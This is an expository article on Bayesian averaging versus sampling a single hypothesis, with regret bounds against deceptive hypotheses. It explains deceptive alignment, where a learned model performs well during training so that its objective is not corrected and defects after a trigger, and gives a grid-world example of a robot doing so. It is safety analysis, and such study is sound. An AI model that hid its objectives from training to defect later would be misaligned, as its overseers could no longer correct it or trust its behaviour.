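# Sampling one hypothesis or averaging over all: regret bounds against deceptive hypotheses, and whether ensembles and weight averaging recover them

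## Two ways to predict from many hypotheses, and what a deceptive one does

Bayesian prediction is a way to forecast the next item of a sequence without knowing what process generates it. The learner starts with many hypotheses about that process and gives each a weight. As data arrive, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted well and lowers the others. A Bayes predictor forecasts by taking the weighted average of all the hypotheses' forecasts. A Gibbs predictor instead picks one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its weight, and uses that hypothesis's forecast.

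Sampling one hypothesis and averaging over all of them often work about equally well on ordinary data. Their performance differs when some hypotheses predict well for a long time in order to do damage later. AI safety researchers worry about this case because a neural network, once trained, acts as one hypothesis rather than an average over many. Even in this case, the average has a proven limit on its total extra loss, but that limit does not carry over to a single network that is drawn once and kept. It is an open question how far the limit can be recovered by having several networks vote, or by averaging their parameters to make one network.

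### Hypotheses and their weights

A hypothesis here is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation given the past. *Consistency Theorems for Discrete Bayesian Learning* (Poland, 2006) defines it as a function from inputs to probability distributions, where the input may be the entire history. "The coin is fair" is a hypothesis, and so is a neural network with fixed parameters that outputs probabilities for the next word.

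Before any data arrive, each hypothesis $h$ has a prior weight $w(h)$ greater than zero, and the prior weights add up to 1. One common choice treats hypotheses as computer programs and makes the weight proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$, so each extra bit of program halves the weight. The prior expresses a belief, and as Poland points out, using it does not require assuming that a real process picked the true hypothesis at random.

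Bayes' rule then turns weights into new weights. Write $x_t$ for the observation at step $t$, $x_{<t}$ for everything before it, and $w_t(h)$ for the posterior weight that $h$ holds just before step $t$. After $x_t$ arrives,

$$w_{t+1}(h)=\frac{w_t(h)\,h(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{g} w_t(g)\,g(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

Under one hypothesis, a coin is fair and lands heads with probability 0.5. Under another, it is loaded and lands heads with probability 0.9. The fair hypothesis starts with prior weight 0.8 and the loaded one with 0.2. If the coin lands heads, we multiply each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to heads, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Dividing both by their sum, 0.58, gives posterior weights of 0.69 and 0.31. A second head changes the weights to 0.55 and 0.45, and a third changes them to 0.41 and 0.59, so the loaded hypothesis then has more weight.

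### Averaging, drawing, or taking the favourite

The posterior average, or Bayes predictor, multiplies each hypothesis's forecast by its current weight and adds up the results:

$$\xi(x\mid x_{<t})=\sum_h w_t(h)\,h(x\mid x_{<t}).$$

After three heads, the average gives the next head a probability of 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.59 × 0.9, or about 0.74. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) also describes the same predictor in a second way, where the probability of a whole sequence is the prior-weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give it. For three heads this is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.729, or about 0.246. Multiplying the average's three successive forecasts (0.58, 0.624 and 0.679) gives the same number.

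No hypothesis in the example gives heads a probability of 0.74. In *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*, Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) note that averaging may produce a rule outside the class of hypotheses the learner started with, which they consider a philosophical and perhaps a practical drawback. With neural networks, the drawback is practical because an exact average requires running every network that still has weight.

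A Gibbs predictor avoids this by drawing one hypothesis $H$ with

$$P(H=h)=w_t(h)$$

and forecasting with $H(x\mid x_{<t})$. In the coin example it forecasts 0.5 with probability 0.41 and 0.9 with probability 0.59, and never anything in between. Two versions of it behave very differently over time. In a single draw, the learner picks $H$ once, at the end of training say, and uses it at every later step whatever happens. In a repeated draw, the learner updates the posterior after each observation and draws afresh from the new weights. Poland analyses the repeated draw under the name "stochastic model selection". There are half-way cases too. The Gibbs classifier in *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests* (2018) draws a fresh hypothesis for each input, but from a distribution that stays fixed, so it redraws without learning anything from the latest outcome.

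The maximum a posteriori or MAP predictor uses no randomness. It takes the hypothesis with the largest current weight,

$$h^*_t=\arg\max_h w_t(h),$$

and forecasts with that one. After three heads it says 0.9 and drops the fair coin entirely, although the fair coin still holds 41% of the weight. Haussler and colleagues warn that this choice maximizes the chance of naming the right hypothesis and can still predict quite poorly.

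Theorists who write about Gibbs classifiers rarely recommend using them. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022), a thesis, explains that this is because a random draw adds variance, which aggregating over the posterior removes. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) reports that in practice a weighted vote tends to replace the random classifier. In deep learning, by contrast, people usually train one network and deploy it. That network has the form of a single draw, although how closely training resembles a draw from a posterior is contested.

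The name "Gibbs" also belongs to something else. A Gibbs posterior is a set of weights, and it leaves open how anyone predicts with them. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, defines it by

$$\hat\rho_\lambda(h)\;\propto\; w(h)\,e^{-\lambda r(h)},$$

where $r(h)$ is the average loss of $h$ on the data and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the data count against the prior. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) uses such weights where no probability model of the data exists, or where the aim is to minimize some chosen loss. The ordinary posterior is the special case in which the loss is minus the log of the probability and $\lambda$ equals the number of observations. One can average over a Gibbs posterior or draw from it. Alquier describes a standard forecaster, the exponentially weighted average, that does the former: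 it has Gibbs weights and is not a Gibbs predictor.

### Loss, regret and the realizable case

Log loss and 0-1 loss are two ways to score predictors. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened, measured in nats. It is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.11 for 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, 6.9 for 0.001, and infinite for 0. The 0-1 loss is a cruder score, 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so it never exceeds 1 on a single step. Under 0-1 loss, the natural counterpart of averaging probabilities is a weighted majority vote, where the learner predicts the outcome with the larger share of posterior weight.

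Regret measures a predictor against a hypothesis instead of against perfection. It is the predictor's total loss minus the total loss of a chosen comparison hypothesis $h$. If $p_t(x_t)$ is the probability the predictor gave to the observation at step $t$, then under log loss

$$\text{Regret}_T(h)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\ln p_t(x_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\ln h(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

Over the three heads, the posterior average loses 1.40 nats and the loaded-coin hypothesis loses 0.32, so the average's regret against the loaded coin is about 1.1 nats. The fair-coin hypothesis loses 2.08 nats, so the average's regret against it is negative.

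Most regret bounds, as Alquier remarks, need no assumption about how the data arise. But low regret means little if the comparison hypothesis is bad. In the realizable case, a good one exists because the process that generates the data is among the hypotheses with positive prior weight. Poland's theorems assume this case, and he notes that outside it one can construct examples where any Bayesian learner does very badly. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) assumes it for a learner that imitates a person. The paper's toy example has about half a million models of a travel agency employee who picks restaurants for fussy clients, and the true model is one of them.

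People disagree about whether the assumption holds outside toy examples. Michael Cohen's post on that work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, defends it by arguing that an imitator can be bigger than the person it imitates. The essay *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* replies that a class containing an exact copy of someone's brain would have to be absurdly large, since just 100 neurons with ten distinguishable settings each already give $10^{100}$ hypotheses. That objection looks right if the hypothesis must be exact, but a regret bound requires only a comparison hypothesis that predicts well and has some prior weight.

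### Deceptive hypotheses

An honest hypothesis here is one that predicts correctly both during and after training. A deceptive hypothesis predicts as well as an honest one during training in order to predict or act harmfully later. Its defection is the first step at which its prediction differs from the honest one.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) is the best-known statement of the worry that training might produce such a thing. It discusses learned models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, which it calls mesa-optimizers. Training selects models only by how well their outputs score, so it does not favour either of two models that have different objectives but the same outputs. Suppose a model has an objective that extends beyond the present round of training, has some representation of what training rewards, and expects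 the adjustments to stop one day. It then has a reason to score well until they stop, because scoring badly would get its objective changed. The paper calls this hypothetical behaviour deceptive alignment and is also the source of the word "defection".

A small grid world illustrates the incentive to deceive. Training rewards a robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes, of which the first two are training. If the robot goes to B during training, training rewrites its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it can go to B in the remaining three. An optimizer that knows these rules therefore goes to A during training.

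This argument is about incentives, and the 2019 paper offers no experiment to support it. The paper also separates the question of whether its conditions are possible from whether they are likely. For the theory of prediction, though, the motive hardly matters. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls any hypothesis with catastrophic output "malign", whether or not a search for goals goes on inside it. Motive doesn't enter the calculation of posterior weights either, so a network with a planted backdoor and a scheming one affect the weights in the same way if they make the same predictions.

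The same essay doubts that a prior in favour of short programs would deal with the problem, even though a deceptive program must encode an ulterior goal and a plan on top of its predictions. A program that predicts human text already has to represent agents with goals, so a deceptive version can reuse much of that machinery, and a fairly short string of inserted code may be enough to turn an honest program into a treacherous one. Under the $2^{-\text{length}}$ prior, an insertion of seven bits would leave the deceptive version with 1/128 of the honest one's weight. Real insertions would surely be longer, which would give each variant less weight, but there could be a great many variants, one for every possible trigger, and their weights add up.

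### Why good behaviour leaves the ratio alone

Let $d$ be a deceptive hypothesis and $h$ an honest one. Dividing Bayes' rule for $d$ by Bayes' rule for $h$ cancels the sum in the denominator:

$$\frac{w_{t+1}(d)}{w_{t+1}(h)}=\frac{w_t(d)}{w_t(h)}\times\frac{d(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{h(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

While the two hypotheses make the same predictions, the last fraction is exactly 1. So even after a million training steps, the posterior ratio just before defection still equals the prior ratio. Neither more data of the same kind nor cleaner data can change this.

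The individual weights can change a great deal in the meantime. Suppose honest hypotheses have a total prior weight of 0.00099, deceptive ones have 0.00001, and plainly wrong ones have the remaining 0.999. Training removes the wrong ones, which multiplies the other weights by 1,000, to 0.99 and 0.01. The ratio of honest to deceptive weight stays at 99 to 1, so the growth in the deceptive share doesn't mean the data was evidence for deceptive hypotheses over honest ones.

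A deceptive hypothesis keeps its relative weight only if it imitates the honest hypothesis almost perfectly until it defects. If the honest hypothesis gives the true symbol a probability of 0.99 at every step and the deceptive one gives it 0.98, the deceptive one's relative weight shrinks by a factor of about 26,000 over a thousand steps.

Poland also mentions near-identical hypotheses but doesn't consider them a problem, because a learner used only for prediction can choose either one, even though nobody can tell which is true. This holds if the hypotheses always agree. But a learner can check only past agreement, and a deceptive hypothesis agrees with the true one in the past and diverges later.

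The prior ratio therefore matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one commenter suggests that the whole approach could fail if the ratio of treacherous weight to the correct model's weight is too large, and later assigns a significant probability to its being $2^{100}$ or more.

### A case with round numbers

Suppose training ends with honest hypotheses holding 99% of the posterior weight and deceptive ones 1%, which is a generous assumption by the standards of that discussion. The honest hypotheses assign the correct symbol probability 1 at every step. The deceptive ones do the same until a trigger appears, such as a date or a phrase that never occurred in training. From then on, they assign probability 0.001 to the correct symbol and 0.999 to a wrong one. A thousand steps follow the trigger, and the learner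 sees the correct symbol after each one.

The posterior average, the repeated draw and the MAP predictor all update on the feedback, while a single draw stays fixed from the start. Since the honest hypotheses lose nothing, a predictor's regret against them is its total loss after the trigger.

Total loss is an imperfect measure of harm. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* points out that a predictor guaranteed to make very few errors could still make one at the worst possible moment. But without a limit on total loss, we can't guarantee even that errors will be few. We therefore need to know which of these predictors limits the harm the 1% can do.

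## How the posterior average obtains its regret bound

The posterior average limits that harm, because its regret against a hypothesis $h$ never exceeds $\ln(1/w(h))$ nats, where $w(h)$ is the prior weight of $h$. This bound holds for every sequence of observations, of any length, whatever the other hypotheses predict. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls the version with equally weighted hypotheses "arguably the simplest result one can imagine in online learning", and the proof takes only a few lines.

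### Keeping one term of a sum

The proof uses the probability of the whole sequence. Just before step $t$, repeated use of Bayes' rule has given each hypothesis the weight $w_t(h)=w(h)\,h(x_{<t})/\xi(x_{<t})$. Here $h(x_{<t})$ is the probability that $h$ gives to everything observed so far, and $\xi(x_{<t})$ is the prior-weighted sum of those probabilities over all hypotheses. Putting these weights into the average's forecast gives

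$$\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{\xi(x_{1:t})}{\xi(x_{<t})}.$$

If we multiply the forecasts for steps 1 to $T$, each numerator cancels the next denominator, and only the probability of the whole sequence remains:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\xi(x_{1:T})=\sum_g w(g)\,g(x_{1:T})\;\ge\; w(h)\,h(x_{1:T}).$$

The last inequality is called mixture dominance. It holds because no term of the sum is negative, so dropping every term except the one for $h$ cannot increase the total. The dropped terms include those for the deceptive hypotheses, so the proof needs no assumption about how many deceptive hypotheses there are or when they defect.

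Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum of log losses:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\ln \xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\ln h(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;+\;\ln\frac{1}{w(h)}.$$

In the coin example, the loaded hypothesis had prior weight 0.2, so the average's regret against it never exceeds $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats. After three heads, the regret was 1.09 nats.

With $N$ equally weighted hypotheses, the regret is at most $\ln N$. For the half a million models in the travel agency example, that is 13.1 nats, and doubling their number would add only 0.69. In a discussion in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen contrasts this logarithmic bound with the error bound for MAP prediction, which grows in proportion to $1/w$ itself.

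The prior weight of one exact hypothesis can still be extremely small. One commenter in that discussion guesses that a correct model of a human demonstrator would have prior weight below $2^{-10^{14}}$. Even though the regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the inverse prior weight, it would then allow about $7\times10^{13}$ nats of extra loss. Two facts make the situation better than this bound implies.

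First, hypotheses that predict alike can pool their weights. Kakade and Ng, in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, prove a more general inequality for any distribution $Q$ over hypotheses:

$$L_{\text{average}}\;\le\; L_Q+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,w),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,w)=\sum_h Q(h)\ln\frac{Q(h)}{w(h)}.$$

Here $L_Q$ is the mean of the hypotheses' total losses, weighted by $Q$. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one hypothesis, the result is the bound above. If $Q$ is spread over a group of honest hypotheses in proportion to their prior weights, the term is still $\ln(1/w)$, but $w$ is now the group's total prior weight. The proof does not assume that any hypothesis is true, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the data.

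Second, the bound can be applied from any step $t$ onward. The posterior weights at that step serve as the prior weights for everything that follows, so the regret from then on is at most $\ln(1/w_t(h))$. The bound for deployment therefore depends on the weight that honest hypotheses hold when training ends.

"Over any number of steps" does depend on the hypotheses having positive weight. If they form a continuous family, such as all possible coefficients of a logistic regression, each exact setting has weight zero and $\ln(1/w)$ is infinite. Kakade and Ng handle this by letting $Q$ be a narrow bell curve around the best setting $\theta^*$. For logistic regression with $n$ coefficients, inputs of length at most 1 and prior variance $\nu^2$, the average's regret is then at most

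$$\frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{2\nu^2}+\frac n2\ln\!\left(1+\frac{T\nu^2}{n}\right).$$

With ten coefficients, $\nu^2=1$ and $\|\theta^*\|=1$, the bound is about 35 nats after ten thousand steps and 58 after a million, so it now grows with time, but slowly. Kakade and Ng also show that, for linear regression with Gaussian noise, no other prediction method has a better worst case.

### Every extra nat moves weight

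Dominance proves that the limit exists but doesn't show why a long run of errors cannot break it. Bayes' rule does. In the notation of the average, one update is

$$\frac{w_{t+1}(h)}{w_t(h)}=\frac{h(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

The logarithm of the right-hand side is exactly the average's extra loss at step $t$ compared with $h$. If the average loses one nat more than $h$ on some step, then the weight of $h$ grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, on that same step. Adding up the steps, all the intermediate weights cancel:

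$$\text{Regret}_T(h)=\ln\frac{w_{T+1}(h)}{w(h)}.$$

The bound follows from this equality because a weight cannot exceed 1. The loaded coin's weight rose from 0.2 to 0.593 over three heads, and $\ln(0.593/0.2)$ is the 1.09 nats of regret found above. The fair coin's weight fell from 0.8 to 0.407, so the regret against it is $\ln(0.407/0.8)$, or −0.68 nats.

Deceptive hypotheses can therefore make the average incur more loss than an honest hypothesis only by losing weight to that hypothesis. A hypothesis that defects slightly adds little loss per step but keeps its weight longer, while one that defects severely adds more loss and loses its weight at once. The total weight that the honest hypotheses can gain is the same in both cases, and spreading the defections over many triggers doesn't raise it.

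The equality also shows that the bound is tight, because the average's regret reaches nearly $\ln(1/w(h))$ whenever the data eventually drive the weight of $h$ to nearly 1. But it doesn't show when the average incurs that regret. While deceptive and honest hypotheses make the same predictions, the average incurs no regret from distinguishing them, and the amount it could still incur doesn't change.

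### The thousand steps after the trigger

In the running example, deceptive hypotheses hold 1% of the weight. On the first step after the trigger, the average gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.99001 and loses 0.01004 nats. Observing the correct symbol then cuts the weight on deceptive hypotheses from 0.01 to about 0.00001.

The table shows the average over the first three steps and in the reverse case, where deceptive hypotheses have 99% of the weight when training ends.

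| Step after the trigger | Loss in nats, starting with 1% deceptive | Deceptive weight after the step | Loss in nats, starting with 99% deceptive | Deceptive weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01004 | 0.00001 | 4.511 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.094 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-11}$ | 0.0001 | $10^{-7}$ |
| All 1,000 steps | 0.01005 | practically 0 | 4.605 | practically 0 |

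The totals equal $\ln(1/0.99)$ and $\ln(1/0.01)$, as the bound requires, and would be the same after a million steps. Even with 99 times as much deceptive weight as honest weight, the average loses less than five nats in total.

But nearly all of the loss in the reverse case falls on the first step, when the average gives the wrong symbol a probability of 0.989, so a system that outputs the more likely symbol outputs the wrong one. On the second step the average gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.91, but this recovery doesn't help if the first output already transferred the money or sent the password.

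### When one of the hypotheses is true

The regret bound compares two predictors on whatever data arrive. In the realizable case it also limits how far the average's forecasts are from the true probabilities. Write $\mu$ for the process that generates the observations and $w(\mu)$ for its prior weight. The average's expected extra loss at step $t$, compared with $\mu$, is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average's forecast to the true one:

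$$d_t=\sum_x \mu(x\mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\mu(x\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x\mid x_{<t})}.$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the two forecasts agree. Its expected total over all steps is the expected regret against $\mu$, so it is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$.

Ray Solomonoff proved the first result of this kind in 1978, for hypotheses that are computer programs. For sequences of zeros and ones, the expected total of the squared errors in the forecast probability is at most $\tfrac12\ln(1/w(\mu))$. Poland states a modern version using the squared Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. It runs from 0, for identical forecasts, to 2, for forecasts with no outcome in common, and never exceeds the divergence $d_t$. Hence

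$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf E\sum_x\Big(\sqrt{\mu(x\mid x_{<t})}-\sqrt{\xi(x\mid x_{<t})}\Big)^2\le\ln\frac1{w(\mu)}.$$

Poland's proof tracks the quantity $-\ln w_t(\mu)$, which he calls a potential. It starts at $\ln(1/w(\mu))$, cannot go below zero, and falls on each step by $d_t$ on average. It may rise on a particular step because an unlucky observation can count against the truth, as three heads in a row do if the coin in the example is fair. The logarithmic bound cannot be improved in general, because Poland's example of a fair coin among three candidates, with heads probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, has an expected total error of that order.

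The terms of an infinite sum with a finite total must shrink to zero, so the average's forecasts converge to the true ones with probability 1. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* uses the finite total to bound the expected number of steps on which the average's probability for a symbol is off by more than $\varepsilon$. The bound is $\ln(1/w(\mu))/\varepsilon^2$. If the true hypothesis has weight 0.01, the expected number of steps with an error of more than 0.5 is at most about 18.

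Poland's theorem also holds for inputs chosen by any process, including an adversary who withholds the trigger until the worst moment, as long as each observation follows the true probabilities given its input. The bound therefore still holds when the inputs shift between training and deployment, provided that the true hypothesis is also right about the new inputs and the learner keeps seeing the correct answers.

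### Counting mistakes

Log loss makes proofs easier, but people usually care about decisions. In the simplest case, the hypotheses are deterministic, so each gives probability 1 to a single next symbol. One hypothesis, with prior weight $w$, is always right. The learner predicts by weighted vote and discards each hypothesis once it makes a mistake.

When the vote is wrong, hypotheses with at most half of the surviving weight named the correct symbol, since otherwise that symbol would have won. Discarding the rest cuts the surviving weight to half or less. The right hypothesis always survives, so after $m$ mistakes $w\le 2^{-m}$, and therefore

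$$m\le\log_2\frac1w.$$

The regret bound gives the same answer, because whenever the vote is wrong, the average gave the correct symbol a probability of at most 1/2 and lost at least $\ln 2$ nats. If each hypothesis is a program with weight $2^{-\text{length}}$, the vote makes no more mistakes than the true program has bits. Poland gives a similar description of the general result, in which a learner working alone makes no more errors than the number of bits a teacher would need to reveal the truth.

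In the reverse case, with honest weight 0.01, the limit is $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, so the vote makes at most six mistakes. Deceptive hypotheses that all defect on the same step cause only one. To cause six, they would have to defect in six groups, one after another, each with slightly more than half of the surviving weight. If the honest weight is above one half, the limit is below one and the vote makes no mistakes. In the original example, with 99% honest weight, the vote therefore gets even the first step after the trigger right.

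Real hypotheses are rarely deterministic, and some errors cost more than others. Hutter covers any loss between 0 and 1 per step, for a learner that always picks the action with the lowest expected loss according to the average. Let $L_\mu$ be the expected total loss of an ideal learner that knows the true process, and let $D=\ln(1/w(\mu))$. The average's expected total loss $L_\xi$ then satisfies

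$$L_\xi-L_\mu\;\le\; D+\sqrt{4L_\mu D+D^2}.$$

If the truth is deterministic and some action always has zero loss, then $L_\mu=0$ and the average loses at most $2\ln(1/w(\mu))$ in total. In a noisy world, the bound on the average's extra loss is larger, but it shrinks as a proportion of the ideal learner's loss as that loss grows. With $w(\mu)=0.01$, the average loses at most 48 more than an ideal learner that loses 100 in total, and at most 434 more, or about 4%, than one that loses 10,000. *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, an earlier talk (Hutter, 2000), states the corresponding result for Solomonoff's predictor, whose errors exceed those of any other scheme by a proportion that goes to zero.

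Unlike the log-loss bound, this one holds only in expectation and only if the true process is among the hypotheses. *Online Prediction* (Hutter, 2004) compares it with bounds for prediction with expert advice, which weights predictors by their past losses. Those bounds have a similar square-root form, but they don't require the true process to be among the hypotheses, and they compare the learner with the predictor that did best in hindsight.

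### One critical error, and the need for feedback

Hutter's theorem assumes that the loss per step has a maximum, set to 1 for convenience. If the maximum is $C$ instead, the bound for a deterministic truth becomes $2C\ln(1/w)$. In the reverse case this is $9.2C$, so the bound doesn't rule out a catastrophe if a single error can cause one.

A learner that knows the loss from each kind of error in advance can do somewhat better. Suppose a wrong output is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. On the first step of the reverse case, the average still gives a probability of 0.011 that the deceptive answer is wrong. The expected loss from outputting it is 11 times the loss from an unnecessary refusal, so the learner refuses. But this works only if someone has identified the dangerous output and estimated its loss correctly before the trigger appears.

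The bounds also assume that the learner sees the correct answer after every step and updates on it. If the learner keeps averaging after the trigger but has stopped updating, its weights stay fixed. With 99% on the true hypothesis and 1% on the deceptive one, it loses 0.01004 nats on every step, or 10 nats over a thousand steps instead of 0.01. With the weights reversed, it loses 4,511 nats instead of 4.6. Averaging still makes each error smaller, but the total loss now grows in proportion to the number of steps.

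A guarantee exists for frozen predictors, but it covers only data from the training distribution. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* averages the forecasting rules that the posterior average used at steps 1 to $T$ into one fixed rule. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, this rule's expected extra loss on a fresh draw is at most $\ln N/T$ for $N$ equally weighted hypotheses. With half a million hypotheses and ten thousand examples, this is 0.0013 nats per prediction. The guarantee gives no protection against a trigger that never occurs in that distribution, because errors on that trigger add nothing to the expected loss.

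Hutter's loss bound also requires that the learner's actions not influence the environment. A weather forecaster roughly meets this condition, but an agent with access to a server does not, because a bad action could change what the agent observes next or cut off the feedback that would have corrected it.

### How much approximation the bound tolerates

No one can average exactly over all neural networks, so a practical learner would use some other forecast $q_t$ in place of the average's. Suppose that at each step the replacement gives the actual observation at least a fraction $e^{-\delta_t}$ of the probability that the exact average gives it:

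$$q_t(x_t)\ge e^{-\delta_t}\,\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

Taking logarithms and adding up the steps gives

$$\text{Regret}_T(h)\le\ln\frac1{w(h)}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t.$$

The errors add across steps. An approximation that falls short by about 1% on every step, so that $\delta_t=0.01$, can add as much as 10 nats of regret over a thousand steps and 10,000 nats over a million. In the running example, 10 nats is a thousand times the regret of the exact average. The total stays finite over an unlimited horizon only if the errors shrink fast enough. For instance, if $\delta_t=0.01/t^2$, they sum to less than 0.017 nats however long the learner runs.

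Leaving out hypotheses is a different kind of approximation, and its effect depends on which ones are dropped. If the learner drops a million hypotheses but keeps $h$, and redistributes the dropped weight proportionally among the rest, the weight of $h$ rises and the bound against it improves. If the learner drops $h$, its weight becomes zero and $\ln(1/w(h))$ becomes infinite. Bayes' rule multiplies the old weight by a number, so the weight stays zero. In the running example, a learner that has dropped every honest hypothesis loses 6.9 nats on every step after the trigger.

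If a close substitute for the dropped hypothesis $h$ remains in the average, the learner's regret against $h$ is at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the substitute's prior weight, plus the substitute's extra loss relative to $h$. *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) applies a modified Bayesian average to a covering, which is a smaller set of predictors that stands in for a large class, and obtains the best known upper bounds on log-loss regret for many such classes. However, a substitute protects against deception only if it matches the honest hypothesis after the trigger as well as before it. A deceptive hypothesis matches an honest one perfectly on the training data, so a learner that merges hypotheses by their training behaviour could discard the honest ones it needs.

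### Fast rates with approximate posteriors

*Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (Ohn, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of how approximating the posterior affects regret. At every step, the learner predicts with an average over an approximate posterior $Q_t$ instead of the exact posterior $\Pi_t$. According to Ohn, apart from one special case with Gaussian approximations, earlier general results guaranteed only regret of order $\sqrt T$ for such methods, even where the exact average has regret of order $\ln T$. Accuracy at the end of the data is not enough, because the learner uses the approximation to predict at every step.

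The analysis rests on two distances. The first, $\varepsilon_t$, measures how far the exact posterior still is from the best parameter value $\theta^*$. The second, $\alpha_t$, measures how far the approximate posterior is from the exact one. Both are Wasserstein distances, which measure how far one would have to move probability across the parameter space to turn one distribution into the other. Under a smoothness condition on the expected loss, the approximation adds at most

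$$L\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(\varepsilon_t\alpha_t+\alpha_t^2\right)$$

to the expected regret, where $L$ is a constant. A cruder analysis would give a sum of the $\alpha_t$ alone. If both distances shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, then over a million steps the cruder sum is about 2,000 and Ohn's is about 29, before the constants. Approximation errors matter less and less as the exact posterior closes in on $\theta^*$, so the learner can afford fairly rough computation.

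Ohn works out three cases, and in each the approximate average has regret of the same order as the exact one:

- For regularized linear models such as logistic regression, the learner approximates the posterior by Langevin sampling, which follows the slope of the loss while adding random noise. The regret is of order $\ln T$.
- In a model with infinitely many separate parameters, the learner updates only the first $m$ and leaves the others at their prior. The regret is of order $T^{1/\zeta}$, where $\zeta$ is larger if later parameters are smaller and come up less often. No method can achieve a better order, and the memory needed also falls to order $T^{1/\zeta}$.
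- In Gaussian process regression, which puts a prior on whole functions, the learner summarizes the posterior with a limited number of variables. For functions of $d$ inputs with smoothness $s$, the regret is of order $T^{d/(d+2s)}$. With $d=1$ and $s=2$, this is $T^{1/5}$, and the computing cost drops from order $T^3$ to order $T^{7/5}$.

In the Langevin case, the guarantee is for the average over the distribution of the sampler's end points. Each run yields one end point, a single parameter setting. A learner that predicts with that setting is sampling, and it would need many runs to approximate the average.

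These results need stronger assumptions than mixture dominance does. Ohn excludes adversarial outcomes and requires a fixed target $\theta^*$ that can be learned from the data. The logarithmic result also requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl. The other two results assume that the learner knows the smoothness of the truth and the number of steps in advance.

Until a deceptive hypothesis defects, the data cannot distinguish it from the honest parameters, so the requirement that the data reveal the target is not met. The exact posterior then cannot concentrate on the honest parameters, and $\varepsilon_t$ stops shrinking. A single bowl also cannot contain two separate parameter settings that fit equally well, whereas neural networks can have many.

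The Wasserstein distance is also a poor check on whether an approximation keeps rare hypotheses. Suppose the only honest hypotheses hold one millionth of the posterior weight and lie at distance 1 from the rest. Deleting them moves the posterior by only about 0.001, so the approximation looks very accurate. But the average's regret against them, which was at most $\ln 10^6$, or 13.8 nats, is now unbounded.

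## What is lost when one hypothesis is sampled

A learner that repeatedly samples a hypothesis loses the benefit of averaging but can still learn from later evidence, and its total error is still bounded, though less tightly than if it averaged. A learner that samples only once also loses the ability to learn from later evidence, and its total error has no such bound.

### Where the proof fails

The regret bound for the average holds because its probability for the sequence is a sum over all hypotheses, which is at least the term for $h$, $w(h)\,h(x_{1:T})$. A single draw $H$ gives the sequence probability $H(x_{1:T})$, which can be far smaller than that term if $H$ is deceptive. Drawing a new hypothesis at each step gives the product $H_1(x_1)\,H_2(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots$, whose factors may come from different hypotheses. The numerators and denominators that cancelled for the average then no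 longer match, so the product can become tiny.

We can also see the damage at a single step. Jensen's inequality states that for a curve that bends upwards, such as minus the logarithm, the average of the values is at least the value at the average. Hence

$$\sum_h w_t(h)\bigl[-\ln h(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr]\;\ge\;-\ln\sum_h w_t(h)\,h(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The left side is the expected log loss of a draw, and the right side is the log loss of the posterior average. *Information-theoretic Analysis of Test Data Sensitivity in Uncertainty* (2023) derives this relation for Bayesian posteriors and notes that it requires only that the loss be convex. For the first head in the coin example, the expected loss of a draw is 0.576 nats and the loss of the average is 0.545 nats.

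Bayes' rule gives the difference between the two sides, the Jensen gap, a simple form. Since $w_{t+1}(h)/w_t(h)=h(x_t\mid x_{<t})/\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})$,

$$\text{gap}_t=\sum_h w_t(h)\ln\frac{\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{h(x_t\mid x_{<t})}=\sum_h w_t(h)\ln\frac{w_t(h)}{w_{t+1}(h)}=\mathrm{KL}(w_t\,\|\,w_{t+1}).$$

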